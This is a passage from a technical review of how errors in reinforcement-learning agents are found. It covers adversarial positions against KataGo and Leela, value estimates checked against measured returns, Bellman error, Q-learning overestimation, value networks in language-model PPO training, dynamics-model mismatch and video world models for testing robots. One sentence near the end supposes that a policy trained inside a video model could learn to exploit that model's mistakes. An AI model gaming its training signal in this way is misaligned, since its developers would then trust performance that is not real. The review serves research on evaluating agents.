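The evidence for each error is also weaker than the evidence from a lost game, because the examiner can be wrong. KataGo misjudges rings even at 4,096 visits, so an examiner with 800 simulations could miss the same danger. Lan and colleagues asked three amateur players to check 100 examples. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples. They could confirm all the bad moves made by programs without search, but only 70% of those made by programs with search.

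Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also takes the recent moves as input, and the added stones make it look as if KataGo has just played a pointless move. Lan and colleagues found that many attacks on the choice of move succeeded because they changed which move came last. When they averaged the policy over two orderings of the recent moves, most attacks still worked, but the success rate fell from 84% to 58% for attacks that added one stone and from 100% to 89% for attacks that added up to two.

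### Guided search in chess

Fluri and colleagues' tests with mirrored and rotated chess boards need neither an opponent nor an examiner. Most of their tests used random samples, but for rotations and reflections they also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions with the largest rating discrepancies to make new ones. With 1,600 search steps, Leela Chess Zero's ratings of a position and its rotated or mirrored version differed by more than 0.75 for 0.01% of random positions and for 0.08 to 0.2% of those from the genetic algorithm.

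But discrepancies above 0.05 were less common in the guided search (about 9%) than in the random one (15%). A guided search is better at finding severe errors, but the share of failures among the positions it visits isn't an estimate of the program's error rate.

Fluri and colleagues also compared Leela's rating of a position before and after the move it recommended. The rating should hardly change, since it already assumes good play. It changed by more than 0.5 in about 120 of 400,000 positions from real games (0.03%). In one of them, from a master-level game, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the recommended rook move, a mistake that let White force checkmate.

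Researchers now apply such tests to other systems. *Beyond Accuracy*, from December 2025, uses rotations and colour swaps to test language models that evaluate chess positions.

### How common the errors are

An adversary's win rate measures how reliably it can lead a program into positions the program misjudges, not how often the program errs in ordinary games, where cyclic groups are very uncommon. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before their attack.

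Every win by the adversary reveals a real mistake, so the method has few false alarms. Its recall is unknown and could be low. Training rewards the adversary only for winning, so it can learn to exploit one weakness that wins whole games and miss smaller ones. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were variations on the ring. To get the gift attack, they started from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned to build rings.

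## Value estimates checked against measured returns

The adversaries that beat KataGo found positions that it badly misjudges, but their win rates don't show how accurate its value function is in general. To measure that, an experimenter can pick many states, let the agent play on from each one, and compare the average return with the estimate. This measures the value error directly, without requiring anyone to interpret the network.

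### Noise, cost and matching conditions

If the policy or the environment involves chance, the agent gets a different return each time it plays on from the same state. Let $\Delta$ be the value error at a state, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single return, and $n$ the number of rollouts. The squared gap between the estimate and the measured average is then, in expectation,

$$\Delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

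so even a perfect value function shows a gap. If the agent wins half its games from a state and a win is worth 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5. An experimenter who runs several rollouts per state can estimate $\sigma$ from them and subtract the noise.

With a budget of 10,000 such games, the experimenter could play one from each of 10,000 states. This gives the average error with a standard error of about 0.005, but overestimates in some states can cancel underestimates in others, and a single game reveals almost nothing about the error in its starting state. Playing 100 games from each of 100 states shows which of those estimates are far off, but covers far fewer situations. Either test would probably miss KataGo's best-known flaw if the states were drawn at random from its ordinary games, because the sample would contain hardly any of the rings of stones that it misjudges.

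Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, avoided the noise by using simulated robots with deterministic physics and policies. They reset the simulator to a given state and action, ran the policy for 1,000 steps, and took the return as the true value. They discounted by 0.99 per step, so any reward after step 1,000 would count for less than 0.005% of its full amount. One rollout per state-action pair was enough, but checking 1,000 pairs still took up to a million simulator steps.

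Some environments don't allow such resets. For example, an experimenter can't put a physical robot back in the exact middle of a fall. In these environments, the experimenter can only measure returns from states the agent happens to visit, and gets one return for each.

The rollouts must also match what the value function learned to predict. If an agent earns 1 point per step forever, its return is 100 with a discount of 0.99 and 50 with a discount of 0.98, so measuring returns with 0.98 would make a correct estimate of 100 look twice as high as it should be. The policy, including any random exploration, and the rewards must match too. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that DQN, an early deep learning agent for Atari games, trains on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. An event worth 200 points then counts the same as an event worth 1, so comparing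 the agent's estimates with the game's real score would make correct estimates look wrong.

### Why a small Bellman error proves little

The Bellman error is much cheaper to measure. It needs only recorded transitions, so an experimenter can compute it without running the agent again. For a state and an action it is

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy picks there. True values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so they drop out, and only the value errors remain:

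$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

The Bellman error is the difference between the error in the current state's value estimate and the discounted error in the next state's. If the discount factor is 0.99 and every estimate is 10 too high, the Bellman error is only $10 - 0.99 \times 10 = 0.1$.

Suppose a second value function's estimates are each 1 too high or 1 too low at random. The Bellman error is 0.01 in size when two successive estimates err in the same direction and 1.99 when they err in opposite directions, for an average of 1. The second function is ten times as accurate as the first, but its average Bellman error is ten times as large.

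The same relation, applied step after step, gives the value error as a discounted sum of all the Bellman errors that the policy will meet:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

With a discount of 0.99, a constant Bellman error of 0.1 adds up to a value error of 10. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this discount, if the largest Bellman error is 1, the largest value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

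They then tested whether this happens with neural networks. They used three methods to train value functions for fixed, well-trained policies on five simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the network to minimise the Bellman error. Fitted Q-evaluation also uses the Bellman equation, but it takes the next step's value from a slowly updated copy of the network and adjusts only the current estimate. The Monte Carlo method trains the network on measured returns, without using the Bellman equation.

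In one experiment, each network trained on a single run of up to 1,000 steps, and the researchers measured its errors on the same run. Each cell of the table gives the average Bellman error, then the average value error.

| Robot | Bellman residual minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41 / 23.39 | 0.76 / 8.89 | 2.76 / 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07 / 5.54 | 0.12 / 1.13 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
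| Walker2d | 0.16 / 8.87 | 0.16 / 1.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42 / 16.02 | 0.20 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12 / 4.50 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.06 |

The Bellman error ranks the three methods correctly on Ant but in exactly the reverse order on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Someone who had measured only the Bellman error couldn't have known which rankings were correct. These value errors are small compared with the true values, which average several hundred or more on these tasks.

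The errors became large when the training data came from a different policy. Fujimoto and colleagues collected a million transitions with noisy versions of each policy. In the noisiest version, half the actions were completely random. On Humanoid, the network trained by Bellman residual minimisation then had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its estimates were off by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 484 and was off by only 10%. (Fitted Q-evaluation isn't always this reliable. On HalfCheetah, several runs diverged at lower noise levels, and the researchers left them out of the averages.)

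### Transitions missing from the data

A constant bias in the value estimates produces at least a small Bellman error, but when the data omit actions that the policy takes, the Bellman error can be exactly zero while the value errors are large.

Rawat works through a case with only four values to learn. The owner of a vehicle can keep or replace its engine, whose mileage is either low or high. The policy keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage, but the data contain no replacement at high mileage, so they don't constrain the value estimate for it. Suppose this estimate is 10 too high. Keeping a high-mileage engine leads to high mileage again, where the policy replaces it. With a discount of 0.9, the estimate for keeping must be 9 too high to satisfy the Bellman equation, which makes it 13.08 instead of 4.08. The error also spreads to the other two recorded state-action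 pairs, so all three have a Bellman error of zero but value errors between 7.36 and 9.00.

Rawat also trained networks on a model of economic growth, using data that covered only 11 of the 4,795 possible state-action pairs. Over ten training runs per method, Bellman residual minimisation reached a Bellman error about 1,500 times lower than fitted Q-evaluation. Their average value errors over all pairs were 7.38 and 7.31 respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain. Unlike in the robot experiments, neither method produced usable estimates. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value would have matched the best policy in only 6 to 8% of states.

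The Bellman error is still useful for narrower purposes. Fujimoto and colleagues compared networks all trained by Bellman residual minimisation and found that, on the policy's own behaviour, those with lower Bellman error tended to have lower value error, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.99 across the five robots. On data from a slightly noisy policy, the correlations were negative, between −0.46 and −0.83. The Bellman error can also reveal sudden jumps in a value estimate, which is how Hilton and colleagues found their two CoinRun hallucinations, but it can't show whether the estimates before and after the jump were right.

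### The highest of several noisy estimates

The robot experiments estimated the value of a fixed policy. DQN instead learns by Q-learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Taking the maximum introduces a bias, even if the individual estimates are right on average. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0.50, and each estimate is independently 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low with equal probability. The maximum is 0.40 only if both estimates are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 0.60. Its average is therefore

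$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.60 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.40 = 0.55$$

although the best available action is worth only 0.50. With four equally good actions, the average rises to 0.5875.

The bias shrinks when one action is clearly better, because noise then rarely changes which estimate is highest. In Rawat's engine example, the better action at high mileage is worth 0.231 more than the other. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bias the maximum by 0.00001, while errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bias it by 0.18.

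The bias also builds up, because an estimate that is too high becomes part of the target for the state before it. If every state had two equally good actions and every update had fresh noise of the same size as in the first example, the error $E$ would settle at the solution of $E = 0.99\,(E + 0.05)$, which is 4.95. Because this error is the same in every state, the Bellman error under the agent's own policy would be only about 0.05.

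Comparing a value function's estimates with measured returns exposes errors in the value function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) compared the two for DQN and found that the estimates were far too high in some Atari games. Extreme overestimates can be detected without a rollout. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so any estimate above that must be wrong.

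The paper's remedy, Double DQN, separates choosing an action from valuing it. The current network picks the best next action, and an older copy of the network supplies its value. If the two networks' errors were independent, the average in the two-action example would be 0.50, because an action that one network overrates by chance is no more likely to be overrated by the other. But a network and its older copy share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates for this reason. They trained two Q-functions with some shared layers, which reduced overestimation further. Their agent outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. They also changed other parts of training, such as how often the network learns from stored experience, so lower overestimation may not explain all of the improvement.

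Some agents use the lower of two value estimates, which tends to make the values too low. An experimenter should therefore report the direction of the error as well as its size. Overestimates are more harmful when they differ between actions, because they can change which action the agent chooses and lead a planner to search bad actions.

### Value networks in language-model training

Value networks are also used in training language models. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the state is the problem plus the text the model has written so far, and each action adds a token, a short piece of text. The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

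Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, uses a second network to estimate this probability. If the estimate rises after a step in the solution, training makes that step more likely. A wrong estimate can therefore reward a useless step or discourage a good one. The error cannot come from a learned dynamics model, because none is needed when the next state is always the old text with one more token.

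Language models are also unusually easy to reset. An experimenter can return to any point in a solution by feeding the partial text back into the model. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used this in *VinePPO* to check PPO's value networks. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school-level and competition-level maths problems. At each reasoning step, they sampled 256 continuations and used the share that reached the correct answer as the true value.

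When the larger model worked on competition problems, the value network often gave high estimates to partial solutions that almost never led to a correct answer, and low estimates to promising ones. The share of estimates within 0.05 of the measured value started low and rose to about 65% during training.

The measured values are also noisy. When the true probability is 0.5, an average of 256 continuations has a standard error of 0.031, so even a perfect estimate would fall outside the 0.05 margin about 11% of the time. This noise is too small to explain why the network rated hopeless solutions as good.

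Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether the network could at least rank alternatives. They sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether the network gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest measured value. For most of the training, it did so barely more often than the 20% expected from guessing, and it improved only slightly by the end.

Explained variance, a standard quality measure, had not revealed these errors. It is the share of the variation in true values that the estimates capture, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. It can be this high even when the estimates miss the effect of individual steps, if most of the variation is between problems. Suppose the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and each next step raises or lowers those chances by 5 percentage points. A network that recognises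 only whether a problem is easy or hard can't tell a good step from a bad one, but its explained variance is about 0.98.

The ranking test probably makes the network look somewhat worse than it is. Most steps in a solution barely change the chance of success, so the five alternatives often have nearly the same value. With 256 continuations per step, the measured difference between two steps with values near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.044. The step with the highest measured value may therefore not be the best one, and even a perfect value network would lose points in such cases.

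The researchers tested whether the errors hurt training by removing the value network and keeping everything else in PPO the same. Their method, VinePPO, estimates each value as the fraction of nine sampled continuations that succeed. When the true probability is exactly 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, both outside the 0.05 margin. Even so, 70 to 90% of VinePPO's estimates counted as correct, presumably because many partial solutions are almost certain to succeed or fail, and sampling noise is small in those cases. VinePPO also picked the best of the five steps much more reliably than the value network did, though its estimates have only ten possible values, so they will often tie, which could affect its score.

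VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both sets of problems. On the competition problems, it matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer training steps with the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer with the larger one. Each step took longer because of the extra sampling, but the total time still fell by factors of 3.0 and 1.5, respectively. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, which is good evidence that the value errors slowed learning. The models were small by current standards, and larger value networks may make fewer such errors.

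The value network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect the network had memorised early steps, which resemble its training data, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later ones. They didn't test this directly, but PPO diverged when they made the model's sampling more random, which produces more varied text.

Other training methods, such as GRPO, have no value network. They compare each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same problem and give every token in an answer the same credit. This removes one source of value errors, but a useless step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

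### Monitors that watch the training program

A poor value estimate can also come from a mistake in the code. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that looks for such mistakes while the agent trains. RLExplorer records quantities such as rewards, actions and network weights, and warns the programmer when they don't follow the expected pattern.

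The tool has about two dozen checks specific to reinforcement learning, as well as checks on the neural network. For example, it warns if the agent repeats an action more than ten times, or if the rate of random exploration falls too quickly. In DQN programs, it checks whether the older copy of the network is updated on schedule. It also recalculates the Q-learning targets and compares them with the program's own.

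Bouchoucha and colleagues first tried RLExplorer on 11 faulty programs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which contained 12 known faults. It diagnosed 10 of the faults, a recall of 83%. Nine of the 11 programs were for CartPole, a very simple task, and all but one used DQN or a close variant. The tool also warned of problems that the accepted answers didn't mention. The researchers checked these extra warnings by hand and found that, overall, they were related to the main fault. For example, a program that lacked exploration also set off a warning about high uncertainty. But they didn't measure how many warnings were false alarms, so the tool's precision is unknown.

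They then planted five faults in a DQN program and asked 15 people with experience in reinforcement learning to diagnose them. The participants diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes without the tool, and then 3.13 in 10 minutes with it.

This comparison favours the tool in some ways. Everyone used it second, after 15 minutes with the same program, and there was no control group that continued without it. RLExplorer has specific checks for several of the planted faults. The researchers had also marked where the faults were, so people only had to work out what was wrong there. However, faults that people had already diagnosed by hand were not left to find in the second part.

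RLExplorer looks for coding faults, not the learned value errors covered in the rest of this section. A programmer can fix a coding fault by changing a line and training again, but a learned error can remain in the network even when every line is correct. DQN's overestimates, for example, come from the Q-learning formula. An unusual training record also doesn't prove that the value estimates are wrong, and a value function whose estimates are all 5 too high can produce a normal record.

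Rawat describes a common coding fault that causes value errors. Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed time, even if the agent could have continued. If the code treats this cut-off as a real ending, it sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. For an agent that earns 1 point per step and never fails, with a discount of 0.99, the target just before the cut-off should be 100, but the program uses 1. If the agent can't see how much time is left, these false targets lower its estimates for ordinary states.

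Measured returns would reveal that the estimates are too low only if the rollouts continue past the time limit. If the rollouts stop there too, the measured returns contain the same mistake. A similar problem could arise with a wrong calculation of the discounted return, one of the two faults that RLExplorer missed. If an experimenter reuses that code to measure returns, wrong estimates could match the measurements perfectly, so it is safer to write the calculation from scratch.

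## Dynamics models that mislead the planner

Comparing a dynamics model's predictions with real outcomes is usually easier than measuring returns, because recorded transitions already include those outcomes. But a model whose predictions match them well can still lead a planner to choose bad actions.

### One step and many steps

The usual check holds back some of the recorded transitions, trains the model on the rest, and measures its error on the ones held back. For a model $f$ that predicts a single next state, the one-step error over $N$ transitions is

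$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert f(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\rVert^2$$

Other models predict a probability for every possible next state. They are scored by likelihood, which is higher the more probability the model gave to the state that actually occurred. *MBRL-Lib* (Pineda, Amos and colleagues, 2021) describes a software library that computes a score of this kind during training and keeps the version of the model that scores best.

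A second check resembles planning more closely. It unrolls the model from a real state through the recorded actions and compares the result with the real state several steps later. Errors can grow quickly this way. If the model adds a new error $\epsilon$ at each step, and the system multiplies any existing error by $L$, then the total error after $k+1$ steps is

$$e_{k+1} = L\,e_k + \epsilon$$

Suppose a pole leans by 1 degree, its lean grows by 20% per step, and a model adds 0.1 degrees too much at each step. After 10 steps, the true lean is 6.2 degrees and the predicted lean is 8.8. After 20 steps, they are 38.3 and 57.0, an error of 18.7 degrees. In a system where friction shrinks existing errors by 20% per step, the same one-step error of 0.1 never adds up to more than 0.5, so the one-step error alone doesn't show whether a model's errors will grow or stay small.

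Both checks also depend on which actions were recorded. He and colleagues found that MuZero's errors were larger for actions the agent rarely takes, and a planner evaluates many such actions.

### Why the planner finds the worst errors

A planner compares many imagined futures and picks the one with the highest predicted return. This favours overestimates, just as taking the highest of several noisy value estimates does.

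Suppose a planner uses a learned model to compare 1,000 action sequences, the best of which would actually return 10. The model predicts the returns of 990 sequences exactly, but it predicts 12 for the other ten, which would actually return 2. Its average error is only 0.1, yet the planner always picks one of those ten and gets 2 instead of 10. An experimenter who tested the model on 100 randomly chosen sequences would miss all ten bad predictions about 35% of the time.

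As a partial defence, Pineda and colleagues mention averaging several of the highest-rated sequences instead of using the single best one. The plan then depends less on one faulty prediction, but averaging doesn't help if most of the top sequences share the same fault.

### Accurate models that earn little reward

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) studies how well a dynamics model's prediction accuracy indicates control performance. The model is trained to predict accurately, but the agent needs a model that leads to high reward. The paper calls this gap objective mismatch.

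One study trained 1,000 models for cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each model, it measured the likelihood the model assigned to recorded data and the average reward over ten trials of planning with the model. When the data came from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, with many exceptions. When the data covered the whole state space, likelihood and reward had no clear relation. This makes sense, because a model can be wrong about states that a good plan never visits.

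When Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on data from the whole state space, the reward from planning with them rose and later fell, while the error on held-out data was still slowly decreasing after 500 passes through the training data. Choosing the model with the best validation score would therefore have given the planner a worse model than an earlier one.

They then took a cartpole model with a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward while keeping the likelihood high. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before except around step 25. Because the researchers searched for such a model, this doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. The wide spread of rewards among the ordinary models is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

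One remedy they tested gives more weight to training data near the best possible trajectory. This improved performance when data were scarce, but it requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Calculating the validation score on continuous stretches of a run instead of shuffled transitions is simpler, and it made the score a slightly better guide to reward. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task, but becomes critical when its environment changes.

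### Values copied from states that can't occur

Some agents use their model to train the value function as well as, or instead of, planning each action. In a method called Dyna, the agent alternates between real steps and imagined ones. For an imagined step, it picks a real state $s$ from memory, uses the model to predict a reward $\hat r$ and next state $\hat s'$, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$\hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\hat s', a')$$

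Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* that if $\hat s'$ is impossible, the agent never visits it, so real experience never corrects its value. That value depends on how the value function was initialised and how it generalises. The update copies this arbitrary number, which they call a hallucinated value, into the value of a real state.

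They illustrate this with BorderWorld, a grid with a border of squares that the agent can't enter and a goal in the centre that gives a reward of 1. A model that has learned that moving west lowers the x coordinate by 1 may predict that the agent can step into the border. Suppose the border squares start with a value of 1 and the discount is 0.9. For a square next to the border, the imagined step west then has a target of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. If the goal is 20 steps away, walking towards it is really worth only $0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$, so the agent walks into the border. Bumping into the border lowers the estimate a little, but the next imagined step raises it again.

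Their remedy is to run the model backwards. A predecessor model starts from a real state $s_t$ and predicts a state and action that could have led to it, then a state before that, and so on. The agent updates the imagined state $n$ steps back towards

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{i}\,\hat r_{t-n+i} + \gamma^{n}\max_a Q(s_t,a)$$

This target's only value estimate is for a real state. If the model generates an impossible predecessor, that state gets a meaningless value, but the value isn't used to update any real state. The target must span several steps because, if each imagined state were updated from the one just after it, a backward path could enter the border and return, and a real square would again take its value from an impossible one.

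In the first experiment, the researchers gave the agents a model of a 42 by 42 BorderWorld that was perfect except for one deliberate error, which allowed steps into the border. They set all initial values to 1 and compared forward and backward models with one-step and multi-step updates, plus a backward version that looked back only one step. The three methods that could copy values from imagined states soon stopped improving. The other two collected far more reward over 250,000 steps, averaged over 30 runs. Maps of the value function showed inflated values along the border for those three methods but not for the other two, which confirms the mechanism.

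They also tested the methods with learned models on three standard tasks. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three methods at risk of hallucinated values did worse than ordinary Q-learning, which uses no model, so their imagined experience hurt performance. The multi-step backward method did best, perhaps partly because multi-step updates spread information about rewards faster. The one-step backward version also avoids hallucinated values, but it did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld. The researchers didn't measure hallucinated values directly in these tasks.

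Letting the model keep learning didn't remove the problem. An agent that pursues a hallucinated high value collects data there that can correct the model, but a hallucinated low value keeps the agent away, so it never collects the data that would show the mistake.

### When search makes an agent worse

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a planner can fail even if its model is highly accurate. They begin with an example in which the dynamics model and the value function are both perfect. In each state of a chain, one of $A$ actions moves the agent forward and all the others lead to a dead end. Only the end of the chain brings a reward. If the planner tries $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions, the probability that at least one avoids the dead end is

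$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^{n}}\right)^{m}$$

With ten actions and 1,000 randomly sampled sequences, the chance of trying a particular sequence is 63% for three steps but only one in ten million for ten steps. An agent that took the highest-value action would never go wrong here. Practical planners also use suggestions from a learned policy, but the number of possible sequences still grows quickly with the horizon.

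Chang and colleagues experimented with two similar agents. TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead before each action. MR.Q learns a dynamics model only to help train its other networks, and acts directly from its policy. The researchers added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q, removed it from TD-MPC2, and compared the scores on 17 simulated control tasks.

Search raised TD-MPC2's score on 12 tasks but lowered MR.Q's on 16. Differences in model accuracy don't explain this, because MR.Q's model had the lower prediction error on 13 of the tasks. On HalfCheetah, its error was about a third of TD-MPC2's, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 8,395 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 6,502. But these errors cover only the trained agents' own paths, so they don't show how accurate the models were on the other action sequences that a search considers.

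The published version, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, names overestimation as the main obstacle and traces it to distribution shift, a mismatch between the actions in the data and those in the training targets. Once search chooses the actions, the recorded data show what happens after those actions. But the value function still trains towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the policy's action, which the agent may no longer take. If Q overrates that action, there may be no real experience to correct it.

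Chang and colleagues checked the value estimates against measured returns for 50 state-action pairs per agent, repeating each 100 times. Adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task. Ant, the only task where search helped, had the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimates were high on the five tasks where search hurt it.

This is only a correlation, so they also changed the agent. Their version, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate in the training targets and at the end of each imagined sequence. The table shows average scores after a million steps. Gym scores are relative to an older agent, and the others are divided by 1,000.

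| Benchmark | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Reducing the overestimation helped on some benchmarks. With two value functions instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. On the DeepMind tasks it fell by only 0.04, so most of the recovery from 0.65 to 0.81 there must have come from the other changes in MRS.Q, such as rescaling the latent states. Even at 0.81, search was slightly worse than no search.

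Chang and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation matters more than improving the model. Their experiments are evidence that overestimation matters, but they didn't try the same search with a better model. They could have tested the comparison directly by replacing the learned model with the real simulator.

### Replacing one part at a time

That kind of replacement can show which learned part limits an agent's performance. The experimenter runs the planner unchanged, then with the real simulator in place of the dynamics model, and finally with measured returns also replacing the value function. Suppose the scores are 40, 45 and 80. Correcting the dynamics added 5 points and correcting the values added another 35, so the value function was the bigger problem. If the score is still low with both parts corrected, the fault is in the search, as in the chain example.

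Replacing the dynamics first is easier. Measuring the value of an imagined state means starting the simulator there, which is impossible if the state can't occur or is only a latent vector. Measuring values also takes a lot of compute. A search with 1,000 leaves and 100 rollouts from each needs 100,000 rollouts for a single decision.

Hamrick and colleagues made the first replacement in MuZero and gained little. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value network in language-model training. Neither group made both replacements, one after the other, in an agent with a learned dynamics model.

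In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) trained agents on five simulated robot tasks, with either a learned dynamics model or the real simulator. The agents use these dynamics to look a few steps ahead when they update the value function or the policy. The simulator did not make the large difference that would be expected, especially over long horizons, if model errors were the main limitation.

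Even when the simulator replaced the learned model, looking ahead in the value updates improved the best average score by only about 20%, and horizons beyond five steps mostly brought no further benefit. The learned model often did about as well. Looking far ahead in the policy updates could hurt even with a perfect model. Palenicek and colleagues note that Dyna agents do benefit from a perfect model, because they treat imagined experience as real. How much model errors matter can therefore depend on how the agent uses the model, and replacing the model tests only one use.

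Replacing a learned reward function with the true one can also make planning worse. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows this with a simple shooting game. Hitting a target causes an explosion, and the shape of the explosion shows whether the shot earned 10 or 20 points. In one version, the dynamics model used too small an area around each pixel to draw the explosions correctly. The true reward function gave no points for a hit because the garbled pictures contained no valid explosion, so the planner failed. A reward function trained on the model's own pictures learned how many points the garbled explosions were worth, and the planner then did about as well as with a perfect model.

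If an agent's score drops when the experimenter replaces a learned part with the true version, the learned part may still have been wrong, because its errors may have compensated for errors in other parts. Replacing the remaining parts too can reveal this.

### Disagreement between models

An experimenter without a simulator can train several dynamics models on the same task and see where they disagree. Pineda and colleagues describe the standard way to build such an ensemble, which is to train each model independently on its own random sample of the recorded transitions, drawn with replacement. The models should make similar predictions where the data are plentiful, but their predictions may differ widely where the data are sparse. When the models predict different next states for the same transition, at most one of those predictions can be exactly right.

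Disagreement can therefore flag unfamiliar situations even when nobody knows the correct answer. Aminmansour and colleagues mention methods that use a model's uncertainty to cut imagined rollouts short or to give doubtful updates less weight. But agreement doesn't mean a prediction is right. In BorderWorld, ten networks that had all learned that moving west lowers the x coordinate would probably all predict the same impossible step into the border. In Talvitie's game, every model that looks at the same small area lacks the same information. With the ensembles that Lambert and colleagues tested on cartpole, reward also fell while validation error was still improving.

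Taking the lowest of ten value estimates similarly fails to remove an error they all share. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest is on average about 1.5 below the true value. If a shared error also makes all ten 5 too high, the lowest is still about 3.5 too high on average, and the estimates disagree by the same amount as before.

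An experimenter could test how often disagreement flags real errors by calculating the disagreement for transitions with known outcomes, choosing a threshold, and measuring recall and precision. Pineda and colleagues explain how to build and use the ensembles but don't report such a test.

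## Video world models used to test robots

A newer kind of dynamics model predicts video. Given recent camera images and a sequence of actions, it generates the frames that should follow. The actions can be a player's key presses, in models that imitate video games, or the movements that a robot's policy commands. People can watch these predictions directly, without adding a decoder as Guei and colleagues did for MuZero.

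Robot developers want video world models because real tests are slow. AutoEval, an automated test station for robot arms, runs about 850 episodes a day and has to let its motors cool down, according to the robot company 1X. In a video model test, the policy gets an image and an instruction and chooses its next movements. The model then generates what the cameras would see, the policy reacts to those images, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a person or an AI judge decides whether the robot did the task.

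The share of successful rollouts estimates the policy's value, so errors in the video cause errors in that estimate. A developer may then pick the worse of two policies, or trust one that isn't ready. Errors in the video can also harm training. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes training a robot policy by reinforcement learning inside a video model, with an AI judge supplying the reward, before testing it on real arms. Such a policy could learn to exploit the video model's mistakes.

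### Gemini Robotics policies inside Veo

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind checked a video model against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. They further trained Veo 2, the company's text-to-video model, on robot recordings to predict future images from a current image and a list of robot poses. Their two-armed robot has four cameras, so the model generates all four views together as tiles of one image.

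The researchers compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the objects' positions, the clutter and the backdrop, and wrote some instructions with typos or in Spanish. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated episode started from real camera images and lasted eight seconds, and people scored it as a success or a failure.

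The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. With one run per combination, the predicted rate for a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so the order of two policies with similar rates could be due to chance.

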